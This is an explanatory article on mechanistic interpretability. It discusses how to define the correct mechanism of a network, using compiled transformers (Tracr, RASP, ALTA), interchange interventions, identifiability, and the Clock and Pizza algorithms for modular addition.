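# When a trained network and a human program solve the same task differently: what counts as the correct mechanism

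## One task, many algorithms: what "ground truth" can mean

In mechanistic interpretability, researchers examine the inside of a neural network to try to work out the steps by which it turns an input into an output. Most of the networks they study are trained by gradient descent, which adjusts the network's weights (the numbers that determine what it computes) over many examples until its outputs are correct. Nobody chooses the steps the network ends up using, which makes an explanation of them hard to check. If a researcher reports that a network sorts numbers using a particular algorithm, there is no record of the true algorithm to compare the report with.

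One response is to build networks whose mechanism is known in advance. *Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) describes a compiler that turns a human-written program into the weights of a transformer, the kind of network behind today's language models. Because nobody knows which programs trained transformers have learned, the paper proposes using compiled ones as ground truth for testing interpretability methods. "Ground truth" here means the mechanism that counts as correct when someone scores an explanation. Choosing that mechanism is harder for a transformer trained on the same task, since training often produces a different algorithm that gives the same answers. For modular addition (addition that wraps around, like the hours on a clock), researchers have described at least two algorithms, the Clock and the Pizza. So researchers have to decide what makes a mechanism correct before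 they can judge whether a method has found it in a trained network.

### The parts of a transformer

A transformer reads a sequence of tokens, which may be words, pieces of words or digits. Its first step, the embedding, replaces each token with a vector (a list of numbers). Each position in the sequence then carries a running vector called the residual stream. Every later layer reads from the stream and adds its result to it, which lets early layers pass information to later ones.

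The network alternates between attention layers and MLP (multi-layer perceptron) layers. An attention layer contains several attention heads, the only parts that move information between positions. For each position, a head compares that position's vector with the vectors at other positions, turns the comparisons into weights that add up to one, and writes back a weighted average of what it read. In the notation of Lindner and colleagues, head $i$ adds $A^i x W_{OV}^i$ to the stream, where $x$ holds the vectors at all positions, $A^i = \mathrm{softmax}(x W_{QK}^i x^T)$ is the table of weights, and the two $W$ matrices belong to the head. An MLP layer processes each position's vector separately, using a matrix, a simple non-linear function and another matrix. The network then turns its final vector into logits, one score for each possible answer, and outputs the answer with the highest score.

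### Function and algorithm

A function is a mapping from inputs to outputs, whatever steps lie in between. An algorithm is the sequence of those steps. An example task is putting the numbers 7, 2, 5 in ascending order.

For each number, one sorting algorithm counts how many of the others are smaller and uses that count to place it. In the list 7, 2, 5, the counts are two, none and one, so 2 goes first, 5 second and 7 third. Lindner and colleagues compile a sorting program of this kind, which suits a transformer well because an attention head can compare a number with all the others at once.

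Another algorithm is bubble sort, which *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) uses as a worked example. It compares the first two numbers and swaps them if the left one is larger, so 7, 2, 5 becomes 2, 7, 5. It then does the same with the second and third numbers, which gives 2, 5, 7, and goes through the list again until a pass makes no swaps.

Both end at 2, 5, 7. Counting produces the intermediate values 2, 0, 1, while swapping produces the half-sorted list 2, 7, 5, so checking only the final answers on lists without repeats can't distinguish them. On 4, 4, 1, however, plain counting sends both fours to the same place and leaves the last place empty, while swapping still works. The basic sorting program in *Tracr* therefore covers only lists without repeats. Whether two algorithms compute the same function depends on the set of inputs, and a difference in mechanism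 that doesn't affect the answers on one set can affect them on a wider one.

Cognitive scientists have long worked with this distinction. In 1982 the computational neuroscientist David Marr proposed that an information-processing system can be studied at three levels, and *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (Ku, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) applies his scheme to AI. The computational level concerns the problem the system solves and the ideal solution. The algorithmic level concerns the representations and steps that produce the solution, and the implementation level concerns how physical parts, such as the weights and units of a neural network, realise those steps. Marr illustrated the computational level with a cash register, whose total must not depend on the order in which items are rung up. That requirement comes from arithmetic, regardless of how the machine works. Ku and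 colleagues illustrate the algorithmic level with birds, which all face the same aerodynamic problem but solve it with patterns of flapping and soaring that differ between species. Counting and swapping likewise solve one problem by different steps, and either could be carried out by a transformer, a laptop or a person with a pencil.

### Three candidates for the correct mechanism

Suppose a transformer trained to sort does so by swapping elements, while the reference program, the human-written program researchers compare it against, sorts by counting. Researchers apply an interpretability method to the network and conclude that it swaps. That conclusion is correct if "ground truth" means the algorithm the network uses, but not if it means the reference program's algorithm.

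If ground truth specifies only the input-output function, an explanation is correct whenever the algorithm it describes performs the task. If the task is sorting, any algorithm that sorts qualifies, including one that works by counting. Every accurate network then matches every accurate program, so this standard can't be used to choose between mechanisms.

If the human's program is treated as the correct answer, explanations of the network are graded against something written without looking at it. The method that reported swapping now fails, although it described the network correctly, and a method that reports counting passes, although it described nothing in the network. This standard makes sense for a compiled transformer, because the program produced the weights. For a trained one, it measures how closely training happened to reproduce a person's solution, which may be worth knowing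 but doesn't establish whether the method works.

The remaining candidate is whatever the network does, including its mistakes and shortcuts. *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (2026) makes a similar distinction for a simpler kind of explanation, a list of how much each input feature contributed to a prediction. Ground truth can mean the features responsible for the correct label in the process that generated the data, or the features that influence the model, even if the model relies on spurious correlations. Most evaluation frameworks in that field use the model's behaviour as the standard. The reason, according to the textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023), is that the true explanation depends on the model as well as the input, so a person who knows only the input and the correct label cannot supply it.

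It is natural to judge an explanation of a trained network by what the network does, but that standard means little until we specify a level of description. Davies and Khakzar (2024), in *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability*, point out that without some interpretation, Marr's levels apply to a trained network only trivially. Its representations are then just its vectors, and its algorithm is just the forward pass, all the arithmetic from input to output. Geiger and colleagues similarly concede that, in an obvious sense, we already know all the low-level causal facts about a network. A researcher wants a simpler account that remains faithful to those facts, and there may be more than one.

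### Identifiability

Statisticians call this property identifiability. A statistical model is identifiable when two different parameter settings never predict the same distribution of data, or in symbols, when $P_\theta = P_{\theta'}$ implies $\theta = \theta'$. The observations can then, in principle, fix the parameters uniquely. If two parcels are always weighed together, repeated readings will establish their total weight, say 7 kilograms, but no number of readings will show whether they weigh 3 and 4 kilograms or 2 and 5. Weighing one parcel alone would then determine both weights.

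Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, applied the term to explanations of networks. An explanation is identifiable if exactly one explanatory algorithm meets a fixed set of validity standards. They call two explanations incompatible when both address the same behaviour with the same kind of simplification but propose different algorithms, or place the same algorithm in different parts of the network. The kind of simplification must match because a coarse and a fine description of one machine can both be true.

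How much a lack of identifiability matters depends on what an explanation is for. On a pragmatic view, which Méloux and colleagues discuss, several explanations can coexist as long as each helps to predict and control the network. A realist thinks that the network runs one true algorithm and wants to know which one. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), a position paper on the statistics of the field, argues that realist claims require identifiability because the evidence has to single out that algorithm.

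### Many networks, or many descriptions of one

The remark that a task admits many algorithms can refer to two separate problems. One is that different training runs or architectures reach different algorithms. In *Same behavior, different mechanism*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) construct two networks that behave identically but work differently. A recurrent network (one whose units feed back into each other) and a plain feed-forward chain give outputs with exactly the same probabilities at a chosen delay, so no number of input-output trials at that delay can tell them apart. Recording a single interior unit can distinguish them with odds of 20 to 1 in about 17 trials.

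He and colleagues also trained 30 small recurrent networks to track parity, or whether the number of ones so far is odd or even. All 30 reached 100% accuracy. They then looked for the smallest set of units that carries the parity, meaning that copying those units' values from another run changes the output to match that run more than 90% of the time. Ten networks needed two units, nineteen needed three and one needed four. In five GPT-2 small models that differed only in random seed, the smallest sufficient set for a name-completion task was two attention heads in every model at the 90% threshold, but two or three at 95%. These are counts of the parts that carry a value, which is closer to Marr's implementation level than to his algorithmic level. Three units may update parity by the same rule as two, so the results show that equally accurate networks can differ internally, but not whether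 their algorithms differ.

Each network can still have one definite algorithm despite this variation. For example, one network may sort by counting and another by swapping. There would then be a single answer to how a particular transformer sorts, but not to how transformers sort in general.

The other problem arises when one fixed network satisfies the criteria for more than one explanation. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* gives a minimal example. Units A and B each copy an input bit X, and the output is 1 if A or B is 1. If B is held at 0, the output still equals X, so "X reaches the output through A" looks correct. If A is held at 0, "X reaches the output through B" looks correct for the same reason. Each route suffices by itself, which philosophers call overdetermination. Preferring the simpler explanation doesn't settle which is correct, because the two differ only in swapping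 A and B. Training more networks would show how often training produces redundant copies, but not which explanation fits this network.

The problem also seems to arise in pretrained language models. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) tests every subset of selected neuron groups in models from three families. More than one subset could be enough to produce an answer, and such alternatives were common when the model had low confidence in its answer and less common when it had high confidence. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) describes structurally distinct circuits (subsets of a network's parts and connections that a researcher proposes carry out a behaviour) that implement identical functions in Pythia models of up to 1.4 billion parameters. Neither finding shows that a model has rival algorithms, because two circuits may run the same steps in different places.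 Méloux and colleagues' definition counts such circuits as incompatible, but others might call them redundant.

### Interchange interventions

An interchange intervention is a finer test than switching a part off. Researchers run the network on one input, the base, and partway through replace an internal value with the value the same part takes on a second input, the source. They make the matching replacement in the proposed algorithm and compare its output with the network's. Because the replacement value comes from running the network on the source, researchers don't need to know how the network encodes it.

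Suppose a program adds three numbers, p, q and r, by first computing S = p + q and then outputting S + r. Two networks also add the numbers correctly, and a researcher suspects that a particular unit inside each one holds S. In the first network, the unit does hold p + q. In the second, it holds q + r, and the network adds p afterwards.

| | Inner value on the base | Inner value from the source | Output on the base | Output after the replacement |
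|---|---|---|---|---|
| Program | 3 | 9 | 6 | 9 + 3 = 12 |
| Network that adds p and q first | 3 | 9 | 6 | 9 + 3 = 12 |
| Network that adds q and r first | 5 | 14 | 6 | 1 + 14 = 15 |

On the base input alone, all three give 6. After the replacement, the network that adds q and r first gives 15, while the program gives 12, so the explanation fails for that network.

Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is the share of such replacements in which the network's output matches the program's. With $N$ possible inputs, and every ordered pair of them serving once as base and source,

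$$\mathrm{IIA} = \frac{\text{number of pairs on which the two outputs agree}}{N^2}.$$

If p, q and r can each be only 0 or 1, there are 8 inputs and 64 pairs. The network that adds p and q first agrees with the program on all 64. The other network agrees on only 24, an IIA of 37.5%, although it gets every sum right. *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (Geiger, Wu and colleagues, 2021), which proposed the measure, describes a small Boolean network that is correct on all four of its inputs but has an IIA of 81.25%, because 6 of the 32 replacements give the wrong output. When base and source are the same input, the replacement changes nothing and IIA reduces to ordinary accuracy, as the paper notes.

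A low score counts against an algorithm only in combination with an alignment, meaning a choice of which parts of the network stand for which variable. The network might still implement the algorithm, spread over other units. In *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023) give an example of a network that has perfect accuracy on the task but fails the interventions. They conclude that the proposed algorithm is not an abstraction of the network "under this alignment".

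The test does break some ties. In the network with two copies of X, take a base of 1 and a source of 0 and replace A alone. The explanation that runs through A predicts an output of 0, but B still holds 1, so the output stays 1. That explanation scores 3 out of 4, as does the one that runs through B. Only the explanation in which A and B carry X together gets all four right. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends richer interventions of this kind as the main remedy for overdetermination, but warns that IIA scores one hypothesis at a time, and a high score for one does not rule out a high score for an incompatible one.

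The adding task shows how that can happen. A third network keeps p, q and r in three separate units and adds them all in a single step. If we align S with the first two units and replace both from the source, the network gives 4 + 5 + 3 = 12, as the program requires. A rival program adds q and r first. If we align its inner value with the last two units and replace those, the network gives 1 + 5 + 9 = 15, as the rival requires. Both programs score 100% on every pair, in one network with fixed weights, so a researcher who had thought of only one of them would have seen a perfect score and had no reason to look for the other. Both groupings are legitimate under the definition of abstraction in Geiger and colleagues, which lets one variable of the program stand for a group of units. One could still argue that "add all three at once" describes the network better, and that the two-step programs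 are coarse groupings of it. Replacing the middle unit alone would favour that reading, since neither program has an intermediate value for q by itself.

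## Transformers built from a program: what compilation fixes and what it leaves open

The weights of a compiled transformer come from a known program, so a researcher can say before running the network which variables it holds, where, and in what order it computes them, and can then check whether an interpretability method recovers them. But knowing the weights' origin doesn't necessarily rule out other descriptions. The network that added three numbers in a single step fitted two different programs, and it would fit both however its weights were produced.

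### RASP

*Thinking Like Transformers* (Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav, 2021) introduced RASP (Restricted Access Sequence Processing), a programming language whose operations correspond to the parts of a transformer. A RASP program works on sequences with one entry per input position, and a function that produces such a sequence is called a sequence operation, or s-op. The language has two built-in s-ops: `tokens`, which returns the input, and `indices`, which returns the positions, counted from 0. On the input "hello", `indices` returns 0, 1, 2, 3, 4.

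Elementwise operations, which correspond to MLP layers, change each entry without using any other position. For instance, multiplying `indices` by 3 gives 0, 3, 6, 9, 12. To move information between positions, a program uses `select` and `aggregate`, which together correspond to an attention head. `select` records whether a condition holds for each pair of positions. For each position, `aggregate` then averages the values at the positions that `select` picked out.

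The following program computes, at each position, what share of the tokens so far are "x":

```
is_x = (tokens == "x")
prevs = select(indices, indices, <=)
frac_prevs = aggregate(prevs, is_x)
```

On the input x, a, c, x, the first line gives 1, 0, 0, 1. For each position, the second line selects that position and all earlier ones. Averaging the first line's values over the selected positions gives 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/2.

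Weiss and colleagues used RASP programs to work out how many layers and heads a task requires, but they did not address how to calculate the weights. They also trained transformers on eight tasks for which they had written programs, and judged that the attention patterns fully matched the program's on only one task.

### From program to weights

Tracr calculates the weights from a program written in a slightly restricted version of RASP, in which the programmer must state how the network should encode each variable. A categorical variable gets a one-hot code, which has one dimension for each possible value, with a 1 in the current value's dimension and 0 in the others. A numerical variable is stored as a magnitude along a single dimension. Every input must also begin with a beginning-of-sequence token, for reasons explained in the sorting example.

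Lindner and colleagues describe six steps:

1. Tracr traces the program and builds a graph of its operations, running from `tokens` and `indices` to the output.
2. It works out which values each operation can produce. The list is finite because the programmer fixes the vocabulary and the maximum length in advance. With at most three tokens, the share of "x" can only be 0, 1/3, 1/2, 2/3 or 1.
3. It translates each operation separately. Elementwise operations become MLP blocks, which act as lookup tables when the variables are categorical. A `select` and its `aggregate` become an attention block, with the condition determining $W_{QK}$ and the averaging determining $W_{OV}$.
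4. It assigns the blocks to layers so that every value is ready before a later block needs it. The method is approximate, so the network is correct but sometimes has more layers than necessary.
5. It gives each variable its own subspace of the residual stream, at right angles to all the others, and reserves that subspace for the whole length of the network.
6. It merges blocks that run in parallel and writes out the final weight matrices.

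The fifth step makes these networks unusually easy to read. Because the subspaces are orthogonal, writing to one variable leaves the others unchanged, and anyone who knows the program can label every dimension of the stream. The token-fraction network has 14 dimensions: 12 hold the input (tokens, positions and a constant), and the other two hold `is_x` and `frac_prevs`.

### Sorting 3, 1, 2

The basic sorting program, `sort_unique`, uses four operations to sort by counting. For each token, the first `select` finds the tokens with lower values, and `selector_width` counts them. The program stores this count as `target_pos`, the token's position in the sorted output. A second `select` matches each output position with the token that belongs there, and `aggregate` copies the token to that position.

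The paper's listing uses "<=" for the first comparison, but the code released by DeepMind, the laboratory behind Tracr, uses "<". With "<=", each number would be included in its own count, so every target would be one place too far to the right.

An attention head can't count tokens directly because it returns averages. Tracr therefore makes the head always attend to the beginning-of-sequence token, and gives that token the value 1 and all others the value 0. If the head also selects $w$ other tokens, the average is $x = 1/(1+w)$, and the next MLP layer recovers $w$ by computing $1/x - 1$.

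| Token | Smaller tokens | Average from the head | Target position |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 and 2 | 1/3 | 2 |
| 1 | none | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 1/2 | 1 |

A second attention head moves the tokens. Output position 0 selects the token whose target is 0, which is the 1. Position 1 selects the 2 and position 2 selects the 3, so the output is 1, 2, 3.

To handle repeated numbers, a longer version of the program first adds a small fraction of each token's position to its value. For a maximum length of three, 4, 4, 1 becomes 4, 4.33, 1.67. The target positions are then 1, 2 and 0, and the output is 1, 4, 4. On lists of distinct whole numbers, the two programs give identical answers but compile to different networks, because the longer one has an extra variable. Compilation therefore establishes which program a network implements, even on inputs where both programs give the same answers.

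### Compressing a compiled network

Reserving separate dimensions for every variable is wasteful, and trained networks probably don't do it. Many researchers think these networks use superposition instead, which means representing more features than dimensions by letting the features' directions overlap. Lindner and colleagues therefore tried to compress compiled networks into fewer dimensions, both to study superposition and to see whether Tracr could produce more realistic networks.

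They trained a single matrix $W$, which converts the original stream of $D$ dimensions into a smaller one of $d$ dimensions. The network applies $W$ whenever a layer writes to the stream and its transpose whenever a layer reads from it. All the other weights stayed frozen. Training minimised

$$\mathbb{E}_x\left[\mathcal{L}_{\text{out}}(W,x) + \sum_i \left(h_i(x) - \hat{h}_{W,i}(x)\right)^2\right],$$

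where $\mathcal{L}_{\text{out}}$ measures errors in the final answer, $h_i(x)$ is the output of layer $i$ in the original network and $\hat{h}_{W,i}(x)$ is the corresponding output in the compressed one. The second term matters because it penalises a compressed network that gets the right answers through different internal values.

Compressing the token-fraction network from 14 dimensions to 6 caused essentially no loss of performance, but compressing it further made it worse. Labels on the original dimensions showed what the matrix had kept. At 8 dimensions, the input "x", `is_x` and `frac_prevs` each mostly had a separate dimension. The matrix had dropped the other letters, which the task doesn't need, and had packed the position codes into overlapping directions. Principal component analysis, a standard way to reduce dimensions by keeping the directions with the most variation, did not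 separate needed from unneeded variables in this way.

The overlap may not be typical of such tasks. In *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025) estimated how many features a layer encodes per neuron. Compressing networks for algorithmic tasks did not seem to raise this number above one, which they attribute to inputs that are not sparse enough.

After compression, the sorting network still sorted almost perfectly, but its layer outputs no longer matched the original's. Lindner and colleagues found that the average cosine similarity between them stayed around 0.8, where 1 means two vectors point in the same direction and 0 means they are at right angles. They traced the discrepancy to `target_pos`, the target position, which the compiled network stores as a one-hot code. The compressed network appeared to use a single dimension instead, which suggests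 that it had switched to a numerical code.

### A new algorithm or a new encoding?

If the compressed network still counts the smaller tokens and moves each token to the resulting position, it follows the same steps as the program and only represents the intermediate result differently. For position 2, one network has 0, 0, 1 where the other has something like the number 2. Cosine similarity is a poor guide to whether the steps match, because it falls whenever the vectors differ, even when they represent the same value. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) describes this kind of compression as largely unfaithful to the original program, but bases that description on cosine similarity.

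It is arguably a new algorithm. Marr's algorithmic level covers representations as well as steps, and changing the representation can force later steps to change. With one-hot codes, an attention head can test whether two positions are equal by taking the dot product of their codes, which is 1 if they match and 0 otherwise. Multiplying two ordinary numbers doesn't test equality, which is one reason Tracr allows only categorical variables in the comparisons an attention head makes.

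An interchange intervention could help decide whether a compressed network still uses target positions as the program does. Suppose the base input is 3, 1, 2, with targets 2, 0, 1, and the source input is 1, 3, 2, with targets 0, 2, 1. If we replace the base's targets with the source's, the program sends the 3 to position 0, the 1 to position 2 and the 2 to position 1, and outputs 3, 2, 1. A compressed network that also outputs 3, 2, 1 would be using target positions in the same way, even if it encodes them differently. Lindner and colleagues report layer similarity but not this test, so their experiment leaves the question open. The layers' own weights stayed frozen, which makes a new encoding the more likely explanation but does not prove it.

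### Programs that training does not find

A compiler can also show that a transformer can run a program, but not that training would produce it. *What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?* (2023) points out that short RASP programs define functions that are easy for a transformer to represent. *ALTA* (Shaw, Cohan and colleagues, 2024) studies cases in which a transformer can represent an algorithm but does not learn it from examples.

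ALTA is a programming language with its own compiler. Unlike Tracr, it supports loops, which it implements by using the same weights in every layer. It also describes each MLP layer as a set of if-then rules, which can take far less space than a table of every combination of values.

One of their tasks was parity, deciding whether a string of digits contains an odd or even number of ones, and they wrote three programs for it. Two sequential programs pass a parity bit along the string, one position per layer, and flip it at every 1, so on 1, 0, 1 the bit reads 1, 1, 0. These two differ in whether they find the neighbouring digit by its absolute position in the string or by its position relative to the current digit. The third program counts all the ones with a single attention head and then looks up whether the count is odd or even.

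Shaw and colleagues trained transformers on strings of up to 20 digits and tested them on strings of up to 40. They trained some with only the correct answers as supervision. For others, they trained the MLP layers on a program's intermediate values and compiled the remaining weights.

| Network | Up to 20 digits | More than 20 digits | More than 20 ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compiled from any of the three programs | 100% | 100% | 100% |
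| Trained on the steps, sequential with relative positions | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Trained on the steps, sequential with absolute positions | 100% | 52% | 51% |
| Trained on the steps, counting | 100% | 78% | 50% |
| Trained on answers only, eight variants | 100% | 49–65% | 48–52% |

Guessing would score 50%. Training on answers alone never produced the general solution, even though the same kind of network can express it and the MLP layers could learn it when shown the steps. The variants with relative positions handled some longer strings, but only if they had no more 1s than the training strings had contained. Above that number, the variants gave the same answer to all strings with the same number of 1s.

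This is how the counting program would behave if its lookup table stopped at 20. It doesn't follow that the trained networks count, because Shaw and colleagues compared patterns of errors, and another algorithm could make the same errors.

The trained networks behaved like the counting program, even though it needs 31 rules to handle the training strings and the sequential program with relative positions needs only 7. This is also evidence against the idea that training favours the program with fewer rules. Shaw and colleagues suggest that training may favour algorithms that need few layers.

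Results were similar on SCAN, a set of tasks in which a network turns commands such as "jump twice" into sequences of actions. The compiled program got every example right, using up to 512 layers. Transformers trained on the answers scored between 1% and 13% on the difficult test sets, and adding layers did not help. Even the two-layer networks fitted the training examples, so a different, much shallower algorithm must fit them too.

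This is partly because the training data don't determine the whole program. Shaw and colleagues call a set of rules minimal if removing any rule, or any condition within a rule, would change an output on the training data. They prove that when the rules are not minimal, the compiled network contains weights that could change without affecting any training prediction. For example, no training string uses the counting program's rule for 25 ones, so the training data can't identify that rule even when they include every intermediate step.

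### A minimum bar

Lindner and colleagues say researchers should treat tests on compiled networks as "a minimum bar rather than a full validation of a technique". A Tracr network stores its variables along individual dimensions and contains little that the program doesn't need, so a method might succeed by exploiting that neatness. Rotating the residual stream would hide the alignment, but other differences from trained networks would remain. RASP's attention patterns are all-or-nothing and its outputs are definite values, whereas a language model outputs probabilities, and many of its parts only make certain words somewhat more or less likely. A method that fails on a compiled network may still work on a trained one, because it might depend on properties that only trained networks have.

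The gap between compiled transformers and current models has grown as architectures have changed. According to *A CPU Inside an LLM* (2026), RASP and Tracr assume MLP biases, absolute positions and a residual stream without normalisation, and components common in current models violate those assumptions. That paper compiles exact circuits directly into the weights of pretrained language models, without gradient training. Only the inserted circuit then has a known mechanism. InterpBench instead trains networks to respond to interventions as a compiled network does, while TracrBench collects a larger range of compiled programs.

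In *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming* (2026), frontier language models received a game's description and source code and wrote the weights of a network that plays it. In one such network, only 815 of the 20,486 weights were non-zero. The models' design notes describe rule-based strategies, and the paper proposes using networks with known mechanisms as controlled tests for interpretability. But a design note is weaker evidence of the mechanism than a Tracr program, because Tracr derives the weights from the program by fixed rules, while a language model could describe one strategy and write weights that carry out another.

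### One true description

We know that a compiled network's program describes a way its weights produce the answers, up to small numerical errors and for the vocabulary and lengths the programmer declared. This rules out many rival explanations. In the token-fraction network, for example, `is_x` and the input dimension for "x" carry the same information after the first MLP layer, so a researcher who looked only for correlations could pick either. But the attention head reads `is_x`, so changing that value after that layer alters the output, while changing the input dimension there does not.

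One program can yield several networks because it doesn't fix every detail of them. The same variable can have a one-hot or a numerical code, and *Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning* (2025) modified the ALTA compiler to store two-valued variables in one dimension instead of two.

Different programs can also compile to the same network. Suppose one program adds 1 to each token and then doubles the result, so that 1, 2, 3 becomes 2, 3, 4 and then 4, 6, 8. Another doubles each token first and then adds 2, which gives 2, 4, 6 and then the same 4, 6, 8. Tracr combines consecutive elementwise operations into one, so with categorical variables both programs become the same lookup table, which maps 1 to 4, 2 to 6 and 3 to 8. Someone given only the weights could not tell which program the compiler started from.

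Interchange interventions don't distinguish the two programs either. Each program's intermediate value depends only on the token, so we can align it with the dimensions that hold the token. If we replace a 1 with a 3 from the source input, the network outputs 8. Both programs also output 8, since the first doubles an intermediate value of 4 and the second adds 2 to an intermediate value of 6. Both score 100%. Requiring an intermediate value to have its own place in the network, separate from the input, would rule out both programs, including the one the programmer wrote.

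## Networks trained on modular addition: the Clock and the Pizza

A person writing a program for modular addition would probably add the two numbers and subtract the modulus if the total is too large. On a 12-hour clock, 10 + 3 is 13, and 13 − 12 is 1. Small transformers trained on this task instead place the numbers on circles and work with sines and cosines. Changing the attention layer seems to alter how they use the circles.

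### A transformer that adds modulo 113

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer to add two numbers modulo 113. The input was the two numbers followed by an equals sign, and the network gave its answer at the equals sign. It had four attention heads and an MLP layer of 512 neurons, each of which applied a ReLU, a function that replaces negative values with zero. They trained the network on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs and tested it on the rest.

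They chose the task to study grokking, in which a network memorises its training examples early but becomes accurate on new ones only much later. Their network soon got the training pairs right, but its test accuracy stayed low for about 10,000 passes through the training data and then rose to nearly 100%. Grokking depended on weight decay, which steadily shrinks a network's weights during training.

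Fourier transforms, which break a pattern into waves of different frequencies, revealed what the finished network had learned. Only six of the 56 possible frequencies had much strength in the embedding, and the later layers used five of them: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. A frequency of $k$ means that the embedding places the number $a$ on a circle at the angle $wa$, where $w = 2\pi k/113$.

Nanda and colleagues proposed that the network carries out three steps for each frequency:

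1. The embedding turns $a$ and $b$ into the points $(\cos wa, \sin wa)$ and $(\cos wb, \sin wb)$.
2. The attention and MLP layers add the two angles, using the identities

$$\cos(w(a+b)) = \cos wa \cos wb - \sin wa \sin wb,$$
$$\sin(w(a+b)) = \sin wa \cos wb + \cos wa \sin wb.$$

3. For each possible answer $c$, the output weights compute

$$\cos(w(a+b))\cos wc + \sin(w(a+b))\sin wc = \cos(w(a+b-c)).$$

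The result of the third step is the logit for $c$. It reaches its maximum of 1 when $c$ equals $a+b$ modulo 113.

The same steps work on a 12-hour clock, where each hour is 30°. The number 10 is at 300° and 3 is at 90°. The angles add up to 390°, which is the same direction as 30°, so the answer is 1. In coordinates, 10 is (0.5, −0.866) and 3 is (0, 1). The identities give 0.5 × 0 − (−0.866) × 1 = 0.866 and −0.866 × 0 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.5, and (0.866, 0.5) is the point at 30°.

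Adding the angles requires the network to multiply a value that depends on $a$ by one that depends on $b$. Attention can do this because a head multiplies the vectors it reads by attention weights, and both can depend on the input. In two of the four heads, both the attention weights and the vectors they multiplied varied as waves of a single frequency, which produced terms such as $\cos wa \cos wb$. The other two heads appeared only to amplify the embeddings.

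The network needs several frequencies because one wave barely separates the correct answer from some wrong ones. At frequency 14, an answer that is wrong by 8 scores 0.998, almost as much as the correct answer, but at frequency 35 it scores −0.990. Only the correct answer scores highly at every frequency, so it has the highest total when the network adds the waves together.

### Testing the explanation

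A sum of five terms of the form $\cos(w(a+b-c))$, one for each frequency, explained 95% of the variance in the network's logits. Nanda and colleagues also removed or replaced parts of the computation (ablation) and measured the loss, the error score that training minimises.

| Change to the network | Loss on the task |
|---|---|
| None | 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Replace 433 neurons with trigonometric formulas of one frequency each | 2.5 × 10⁻⁷ |
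| Keep only the parts of those formulas that depend on $a+b$ | 5.5 × 10⁻⁸ |
| Keep only the five frequencies in the logits | 7.2 × 10⁻⁸ |
| Keep only the ten directions of MLP activity that carry $\cos(w(a+b))$ and $\sin(w(a+b))$ | 1.2 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Remove those ten directions | 5.27 |

Removing what the explanation left out slightly improved the network, while removing what it included made the network worse than random guessing. This is strong evidence that the answers depend on these waves, but it is weaker evidence about how the MLP produces the answers. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) points out that the analysis treats the MLP as a black box, and that much more validation would be needed to show that a model uses the stated algorithm rather than a different one.

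Four more networks, which differed only in random seed, appeared to use the same algorithm with different frequencies. One used 2, 9, 19 and 31, while another used only 40, 44 and 53.

Nanda and colleagues also used the frequencies to follow the algorithm as it developed. Between about 1,400 and 9,400 passes through the data, the network began to depend on the five frequencies for its training pairs, although its test accuracy was still low. It then lost what it had memorised. Partway through training, the network therefore contained two ways of answering the same questions. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, says that researchers have demonstrated this kind of tracking most fully in grokking, and that the analysis recovers the learned algorithm. But other networks may learn a different algorithm.

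### The same task without learned attention

In *The Clock and the Pizza* (2023), Zhong, Liu and colleagues named this algorithm the Clock and asked whether similar networks would also learn it. They trained one-layer transformers to add modulo 59, using 80% of the 3,481 pairs for training, and kept only the networks that got all the other pairs right.

"The Clock and the Pizza" examines two networks closely. Model B has ordinary learned attention. Model A's attention weights are all fixed at the same constant, so its attention layer can add the two embeddings but not multiply them.

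Both models placed the numbers on circles, so circular embeddings alone don't reveal which algorithm a network uses. The same ambiguity limits the results of *Mechanistic Interpretability of Binary and Ternary Transformers* (Li, 2024), which trained transformers in which each weight in most layers could take only two or three values. These networks also relied on a few frequencies, but Li had no conclusive evidence about which algorithm they had learned.

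### The Pizza algorithm

Model A's attention layer adds the two points, which is the same as finding their midpoint apart from a factor of two. The standard formulas for sums of cosines and sines give the midpoint as

$$\cos\!\left(\frac{w(a-b)}{2}\right)\left(\cos\frac{w(a+b)}{2},\ \sin\frac{w(a+b)}{2}\right).$$

The midpoint therefore lies at half the angle the Clock computes, or in the opposite direction if the factor in front is negative. All pairs with the same sum have midpoints on the same line through the centre. The points closest to each line form two opposite slices, which is why Zhong and colleagues called the algorithm the Pizza.

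To find the answer, the network has to double the angle. Doubling also removes the ambiguity about direction, because two opposite directions differ by 180° and become the same direction when doubled. The network can do this approximately with absolute values, because

$$|\cos t| - |\sin t| \approx \cos 2t.$$

The two sides are equal at every multiple of 45° and never differ by more than about 0.17. If the midpoint is $(X, Y)$, the network can compute

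$$|X| - |Y| \approx \left|\cos\frac{w(a-b)}{2}\right|\cos(w(a+b)),$$
$$\frac{|X+Y| - |X-Y|}{\sqrt{2}} \approx \left|\cos\frac{w(a-b)}{2}\right|\sin(w(a+b)).$$

The output weights then combine these two values with $\cos wc$ and $\sin wc$, as in the Clock, and the logit for $c$ is approximately

$$\left|\cos\frac{w(a-b)}{2}\right|\cos(w(a+b-c)).$$

An MLP can compute an absolute value with two neurons, because $|x| = \mathrm{ReLU}(x) + \mathrm{ReLU}(-x)$. The Pizza therefore does not need to multiply a value from one input by a value from the other, and it works in a network with constant attention.

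| | 10 + 3 | 10 + 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Clock: sum of the angles | 300° + 90° = 390°, or 30° | 300° + 120° = 420°, or 60° |
| Clock: answer | 1 | 2 |
| Pizza: midpoint | (0.25, 0.067) | (0, 0) |
| Pizza: angle of the midpoint | 15° | none |
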